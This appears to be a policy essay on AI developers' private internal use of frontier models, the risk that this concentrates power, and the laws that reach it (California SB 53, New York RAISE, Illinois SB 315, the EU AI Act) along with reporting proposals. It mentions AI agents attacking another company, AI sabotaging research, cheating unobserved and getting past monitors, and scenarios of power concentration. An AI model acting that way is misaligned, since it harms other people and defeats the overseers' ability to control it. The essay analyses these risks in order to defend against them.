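OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so a developer's AI can harm another company outside a test. But OpenAI's costly response suggests that it hadn't ordered the attack, so the incident shows what such systems can do but isn't evidence of a developer using them to gain power.

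Deliberate hacking for gain is a crime whether or not anyone sells the model used. The police, cybersecurity agencies and software companies can act against it if they find out. A separation rule wouldn't add much beyond an independent cloud company that might notice the hacking.

### Money

A company could also use a private model to get rich and spend the money on influence. Davidson and colleagues note that about half of the world's economic output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI could do most of that work, its owner might earn an enormous amount. But to earn money from automating other people's work, a company has to sell them something, so its rivals, customers and tax authorities would soon know.

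Trading shares is probably the most private way to make money. Ashdown knows before anyone else what its next model can do, and may guess which software companies the model will hurt. It could bet against their shares without selling the model to anyone. But large trades move prices, so doubling the stake would not double the profit, and other traders would try to work out what Ashdown knew. Brokers and financial regulators can also see the trades, even without access to the model.

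New businesses are slower and more visible. Applied science faces a further delay because experiments take time. A model can prove a theorem using only computing, but a company that uses AI to design a drug still has to test it on patients and get a medicines regulator to approve it.

Davidson and colleagues briefly mention that an AI company could legally outgrow the rest of the country and become its government in practice. Anthropic's annualised sales of $68 billion are about 0.2 per cent of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. By a rough calculation, a company that started at this size would match the rest of the economy in 17 years if it grew by 50 per cent a year, or in about nine if it doubled every year. This assumes the rest of the economy grew by 5 per cent a year.

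At Anthropic's latest rate of 47 per cent a quarter, it would take only four years. But one quarter is a poor basis for extrapolation, especially since growth had already slowed sharply. The comparison also overstates the company's size, because its sales include the cost of things it buys from others, which national output counts only once. Still, even growth this fast would give a legislature several years to respond with taxes, regulation or a break-up, though a response would be more likely to succeed before the company could afford to influence most of the legislature's members.

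A developer can also get rich without keeping a model private. Anthropic's cash after its listing could pay for more lobbying than most companies can afford. It got that money mainly by selling models and shares, so a rule aimed only at private use would not affect this source of power.

### Multiplying the links

Multiplying together a probability for each of the five links gives an unreliable estimate of the chance of a coup, because people could easily disagree about whether a link deserves 50 or 80 per cent. If every link gets 50 per cent, the estimate is about 3 per cent. If every link gets 80 per cent, it is about 33 per cent, roughly ten times larger.

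The calculation also assumes that each link is equally likely to hold whether or not the earlier ones have. That is unlikely, because a company that is extremely far ahead would find every later step easier. Suppose there is an even chance that AI gives its owner overwhelming power. If it does, each link has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and if it doesn't, a 10 per cent chance. Each link still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is about 30 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent if the links were independent.

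One link holding can also make later links less likely to hold. For example, the further ahead a company gets, the more likely a government is to become alarmed and intervene. To allow for this, someone would have to estimate the chance of each link given that all the previous ones had held. Multiplying those chances together would be correct, but they are much harder to estimate.

Several routes could also lead to the same outcome. Suppose getting ahead, excluding outsiders and concentrating access each have a 50 per cent chance, and the insiders can then try strategy, influence, hacking and money. If each of these four routes needs two more steps at 50 per cent, and the routes are independent apart from the three steps they share, the overall chance that at least one works is about 9 per cent.

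| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Five independent links at 50 per cent each | 3 per cent |
| Five independent links at 80 per cent each | 33 per cent |
| Links at 50 per cent on average that tend to hold or fail together | 30 per cent |
| Four routes that share three of their five links, all at 50 per cent | 9 per cent |

Davidson told AXRP in 2025 that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, but called this "very made up". He explained it with two uncertain steps at about 40 per cent each, which multiply to 16 per cent, then wondered whether the answer should be higher because a president or a company could stage the coup. The figure therefore doesn't isolate the risk from developers' private use of their models.

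All these calculations also depend on what counts as success. Taking over a country might require all five links. But a firm could get one tax bill dropped without breaking the law, and might need only a somewhat better model, a few well-chosen legislators and an inattentive opponent.

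## What rules on internal use reach that separation does not

A developer that used a private model to get a tax bill dropped would break no rule about who may own chips, clouds and models. One response is to regulate how developers use their models, regardless of who owns each layer. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have begun to do this, but mainly to prevent disasters and hardly at all to limit developers' power.

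### Why release is too late

METR's January 2025 article *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing a powerful model just before release is too late to prevent the harm it can cause while it is still inside the company. A thief can steal the model, an employee can misuse it, or the model can pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research. Pre-release testing makes sense for cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer, whereas a powerful model can harm people who never use it. At the time, the leading developers' safety policies concentrated on testing before public release, as did much of the work of outside testers, including METR.

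METR also thinks highly capable models might give AI companies "immense amounts of power", and that society probably doesn't want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use these models. It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely, monitor its use inside the company, and disclose how they will manage the risks of models they haven't released. It concedes that secrecy has one benefit, which is that thieves are less likely to look for a model they have never heard of.

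### Four laws and a bill

The table compares the main rules. The federal bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers the duty | What the developer reports | Who sees it | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million a year | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Mass casualties or $1 billion of damage, through weapons, unsupervised crimes or loss of control |
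| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | The same summary; critical incidents within 72 hours; major owners | An office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | The same, excluding lost share value |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Being a large frontier developer | Quarterly summary; critical incidents within 72 hours; annual outside audit | State emergency agency; attorney general for incidents and audits; the public for redacted audits | Catastrophic risk, apparently much as in California |
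| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act is law; signing the Code is voluntary | Placing a model on the market or, arguably, using it internally | Safety framework; serious incidents; a detailed report for models on the market | European AI Office | Systemic risk, including from automated AI research |
| Federal AIREA | Bill | Developing an advanced model for use in interstate or foreign commerce | Code, training data and model weights, on request | Department of Energy | Loss of control and scheming, among others |

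*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, the developer must explain how it handles risks from internal use and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". The developer must also publish a report on each model it deploys, but the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer that keeps a model to itself therefore doesn't have to publish a report on it.

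The quarterly summary is confidential and exempt from public-records requests. A developer can choose a different "reasonable schedule" by telling the state in writing. New York is a little stricter, because under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* the regulator has to agree to the new schedule. The regulator can also share the summaries with other parts of government. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

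New York's fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Illinois requires an annual outside audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls unique among the three states. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law otherwise has the same basic design as California's and covers internal use as well as release, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the quarterly summaries that go to the state's emergency agency.

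The auditor must know about frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report and sends the same copy to the state, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These rules are sensible, but the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the Act and its own framework. A developer whose framework doesn't mention lobbying could pass the audit whatever its policy staff did with the model.

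### Whether concentrated power counts as harm

California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

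Suppose an executive at Ashdown, the hypothetical independent developer, wanted to use the company's private model to gain political power. If the executive asked the model to help design a biological weapon, the definition would clearly cover the risk. It would also cover the model hacking a ministry on its own initiative, provided the expected damage was large enough. But if the executive sat beside an engineer and approved each step of the hack, there would be meaningful human oversight, so the attack would arguably fall outside the definition, though it would still be a crime under other laws. Yet the supervised attack is closer than the unsupervised one to the coup scenarios described by people worried about concentrated power.

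Lawful influence doesn't count as any of the listed kinds of incident, even if Ashdown sends a legislator a hundred well-judged letters. If Ashdown's plans for new products reduced its rivals' market value by $50 billion, New York's law would explicitly exclude that loss from property damage.

Illinois's law generally tracks the other two, according to Skadden, so it probably has the same limitation. The European rules are open to a broader reading. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious negative effects on society as a whole, and the Code of Practice lists the capability to automate AI research as a source of such risk. A regulator could plausibly argue that one company's runaway lead qualifies, but that argument is untested, and a developer could reply that a faster research programme is just good business.

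### Three gaps

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the European, Californian, New York and federal rules and finds three gaps through which internal models could escape oversight.

The rules are often unclear about when they apply to internal use. Neither California nor New York defines "extensively", so a developer could reasonably ask whether it means use by a hundred engineers, a million chip-hours of use or use that the company can't work without. The federal bill's problem is enforcement. It would oblige developers to hand over information on request whether or not they had released a model, but it would enforce this by banning them from deploying a model unless they comply. Since the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, the ban has no effect on a company that never intended to release the model.

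In Europe, the uncertainty is about whether the Act covers internal deployment in the first place. Pistillo regards this as an open question and examines four routes to coverage:

1. The company puts an AI system into service.
2. It places a system on the market.
3. It uses a system and is established or located in the European Union.
4. People use the system's output in the Union.

The first route looks the most direct, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". The fourth might cover Ashdown if the model ran in California and wrote a pricing plan for Ashdown's Paris office.

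Those routes concern AI systems, but the strictest duties concern models, and the relevant article covers only placing models on the market. Kwon and Casper, drawing on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, point to a recital that closes much of this gap. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts the system into service. A model that does useful work inside a company normally has tools and permissions attached, so it is probably part of a system.

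The developer might then rely on an exception for research. Pistillo gives most attention to Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems that a company has developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this covers a model built to study deception, for example, but shouldn't cover one that helps develop the company's next product. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system enters service, but on their reading it stops applying once staff start relying on the system. No court has confirmed that reading, but it seems the better one, since otherwise a developer could avoid the Act by describing all of its work as research.

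The second gap is about timing. Regulators are used to products that come in versions, but a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes, connects to new tools and builds into new workflows throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change seemed important enough to report. The European Code tries to address this by requiring a new assessment when the old safety argument no longer holds, but the developer decides when that is.

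The third gap is that regulators don't know which internal models exist. These models don't attract the complaints, reviews and independent tests that released models do. Under the federal bill, officials could demand a model's weights but would first have to know whom to ask. New York partly solves this by making large developers register every two years, but the register doesn't list their models. The state laws also require summaries, so officials don't automatically get the underlying test results.

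Employees could fill part of this gap. California protects those who report risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois goes further, with quarterly summaries of complaints for the company's directors and access to a state hotline, while New York's Act has no such protections. But California's provisions cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a lobbyist who saw an executive use the model to look for a senator's weak points might have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

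### What an internal-use report could contain

In 2026, two groups tried to specify what developers should report to regulators. The proposal by Charnock and colleagues covers any model that a developer uses for what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research or maintaining its infrastructure, even if the model is also on sale. They would like developers to report every 90 days, or sooner if the use changes significantly. They prefer this to adding a section to the documents that accompany new models, because those documents could leave out work that didn't contribute to a release.

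They give priority to four disclosures:

- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- which safeguards the company uses
- which worrying behaviours it watches for, and how it would respond
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews

The comparison with public models would be the most useful for questions about power, because officials would learn directly how far ahead the private models are. The number and seniority of the people with access appear in the longer list but not among the four priorities. That is reasonable if the main worry is a model escaping control, but someone worried about a few executives would probably put information about access first.

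In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues say the report should contain a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. The developer has to consider two dangers, an AI that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses or steals it. For each danger, the report covers whether the AI or the person has the means to do harm, a motive, and an opportunity to do it undetected.

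The regulator would judge an AI's means from evidence such as its test scores, how much computing is used for AI-designed experiments, and how spending on running research models compares with researchers' salaries. Evidence of motive would include tests that seem to give the AI a chance to cheat unobserved. Evidence of opportunity would include whether the AI can change code without human review and how often monitors catch deliberate attempts to get past them. The insider part covers background checks, security violations, and the number of people who can use the model without safety filters.

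Delaney and colleagues suggest a sequence of questions for deciding when to report. If the new system poses more risk than anything the developer has released, and it invalidates the previous safety case, the developer has 14 days to send a new one. Otherwise its next report is due three months after the last. Ashdown would therefore report a much better model in January, not at the end of March. Several small changes can also together require a new safety case, which addresses the timing gap, though the developer still judges when they do.

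This report would fill many of the gaps in the evidence on automated research. But the insiders it considers are mainly rogue employees, spies and people with a grievance, a description that doesn't fit a chief executive who uses the model with the company's full approval. The harms it lists are sabotaged research, catastrophic misuse and stolen models. It also covers AI's role in "high-stakes decisions", such as approving training runs and allocating computing. A developer could complete the report fully without disclosing how it uses the model for business strategy or lobbying, unless it counted these among its other "significant uses".

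### Measures beyond reporting

Outside evaluators working inside the company could see more than any report contains. In September 2026, Amodei proposed this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match the commitment. No law yet requires either company to keep its promise.

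Short visits have already been useful. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first risk assessment to compare companies. A resident evaluator could also notice changes that happen between such visits. But an evaluator who works at the company's invitation can lose access after an unwelcome finding, so a legal right to stay and to report to a public body would make the evaluator's position much stronger.

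Several independent parties could also get access to the model, perhaps including a legislature's research staff, an audit office, a university and a safety institute in another country. An equal-input duty, by contrast, would open the model to competitors and customers. A few trusted users on the developer's own servers are enough to stop the company from being the only one that knows what the model can do. They would also need a guaranteed amount of computing power, since an audit office with ten queries a day couldn't check the work of an executive with ten thousand processors.

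Logs would help hold senior staff to the rules. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep auditable records of changes, evaluations and incidents. A stricter version would record who used an unreleased model, for what declared purpose and with how much computing power, with no exemption for the chief executive. Someone outside the management chain would have to hold a copy, since an executive who can demand unrestricted access can probably also demand that an engineer delete a log. Because reading every conversation would be intrusive and slow, evaluators could review a random sample, plus any session that used an unusual amount of computing power.

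A law could also limit the purposes for which a company may use an unreleased model. It could permit safety tests and ordinary coding from the start, require approval for work on the next model, and forbid its use for political influence. The ban on influence would be hard to defend in the United States, where the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. A duty to disclose that a model helped write a letter would have a better chance in court. Ordinary coding would also be hard to separate from AI research, since engineers at an AI company do both in the same afternoon.

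In a November 2026 essay, Jakub Pachocki proposes common limits on how capable models may become. The limits would apply to unreleased models as well as released ones, so they could directly restrict a company's private lead. A company couldn't get far ahead of competitors that had already reached the limit.

The limit needs a measure that every developer can apply. One candidate is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*₁ to the first token, *p*₂ to the next and so on through *N* tokens, then:

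perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three correct tokens in a short passage, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A common limit might forbid anyone from training a model whose perplexity on a secret set of texts falls below some number.

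A limit based on perplexity would leave gaps, although perplexity is easy to measure and changes smoothly as models improve. Its value depends on the texts and on how a model divides them into tokens. Later training, or extra computing at the moment of use, can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay above the limit and still build a large private lead in the skills it was meant to control. A regulator would have to add tests of actual tasks and run them on models that nobody outside the company had seen.

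### Ashdown under the strongest rules

Suppose a legislature adopted all of these measures except a common limit, and also widened the definition of harm to include a company gaining undue control over public institutions. The table shows what would change for Ashdown, which rents its computing, while it keeps its best model private.

| Ashdown's use | Under the existing state laws | Under the strongest rules |
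|---|---|---|
| Research | A confidential summary of catastrophic risks each quarter | Evaluators test the model before wide use; a full report follows within 14 days; work on the next model needs approval |
| Strategy | No report unless there is a catastrophic risk | Logs record who used the model and for what; evaluators review a sample |
| Influence | No report unless there is a catastrophic risk | Ashdown discloses its use of the model; the legislature's staff can use the same model to check its claims |

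The strongest rules therefore affect all three uses, whereas an ownership ban affects none. But even these rules don't make the uses harmless. If officials approve Ashdown's research and its model speeds that research up, the company still pulls ahead of its competitors. Giving an audit office access ends the secrecy but doesn't help a rival developer keep up. To slow the research loop, officials would have to refuse approval or set a limit that applied to every developer.

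For enforcement, Kwon and Casper list fines in proportion to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe internal systems, and a ban on releasing models until the company complies. The ban would be a poor choice here because it might barely affect a company that wants to keep its model private, whereas personal liability would be harder to ignore.

### Leaks, false reports, governments and delay

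A detailed report about a secret model is worth stealing because it could help a competitor copy a training method or help a spy get past the company's monitors. Delaney and colleagues would therefore put the information on insider threats in a separate confidential annex, and they also consider the possibility that a misbehaving AI could read a published report. Disclosure can do harm even when nothing is stolen. Charnock and colleagues note that if a developer publicly revealed a large shift of computing to internal research, its rivals might speed up their own research. Regulators can reduce these dangers by publishing only broad figures. Banks and drug companies already give officials commercially sensitive data, but a file on several frontier developers' private models would attract unusually capable thieves.

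A company could also lie in its reports or leave out whatever looked bad. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports are hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because the reports create a record that regulators can use against them later. That seems too optimistic. A developer with a growing private lead might gain a great deal from understating that lead for a year, and a $3 million fine wouldn't outweigh the gain. Embedded evaluators, whistleblowers and audits are better safeguards, especially together, because a company would have to deceive or silence all of them.

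The government might itself abuse the access. An official who learns about a powerful private model may want it for surveillance or for an election campaign, and unlike Ashdown, a president commands soldiers. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If all the reports and access go to one agency under one elected leader, exclusive access may move from a company to a politician. It is safer to divide access among bodies that answer to different people, such as a legislature, an independent auditor and a state government. Companies could also gain influence over their regulator. New York charges the costs of the office that oversees developers to those developers, which gives the office a steady budget but makes its staff's independence more important.

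Finally, the rules could slow safety work. The researchers who would write the reports are often the same people who look for dangerous behaviour in new models, and they need early access to do so. Delaney and colleagues would let developers reuse recent evaluations and write short reports when little has changed, and Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden to come when a company first sets up its system. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview took only a day, but OpenAI says its heavier restrictions in 2026 delayed its research considerably. Requiring approval for every experiment would probably do more harm than good, but a day or two of testing before thousands of staff get a new model seems a small delay.

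### Combining the two kinds of rule

Separation would make some of these rules easier to enforce, because outside cloud providers would have figures that an integrated company would have to supply about itself. Ashdown's two cloud providers know how many processors it rents and roughly how busy they are. If Ashdown reported that its private model used 5,000 processors, but the providers' records showed 20,000 running steadily with little traffic to the outside world, an evaluator would know to ask about the other 15,000. The records could also support one of the triggers that Kwon and Casper suggest, a limit on the total computing a developer can use to run an internal model before it has to comply. A developer running 10,000 processors would reach a threshold of 1 million chip-hours in 100 hours.

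But separation could also remove a developer from the state laws. California and New York apply the internal-use duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control). Google's advertising revenue alone would put its model team above the threshold. If a legislature turned that team into an independent company that sold nothing, the company could fall below the threshold the following year and no longer have to submit quarterly summaries. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product on sale, may already be below it. A threshold based on spending or computing would avoid the problem.

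Rules on internal use would also help enforce separation. New York's register requires privately held developers to name everyone with a stake of at least 5 per cent, which would reveal holdings such as a cloud company's stake in OpenAI. For a publicly traded developer such as Anthropic, the threshold is 50 per cent, so the register would miss most of the investments that a separation rule is meant to cover. Internal-use reports could also show when a cloud company was training a frontier model for its "own operations" under the exemption in Ramzanali's bill, long before it had anything to sell.
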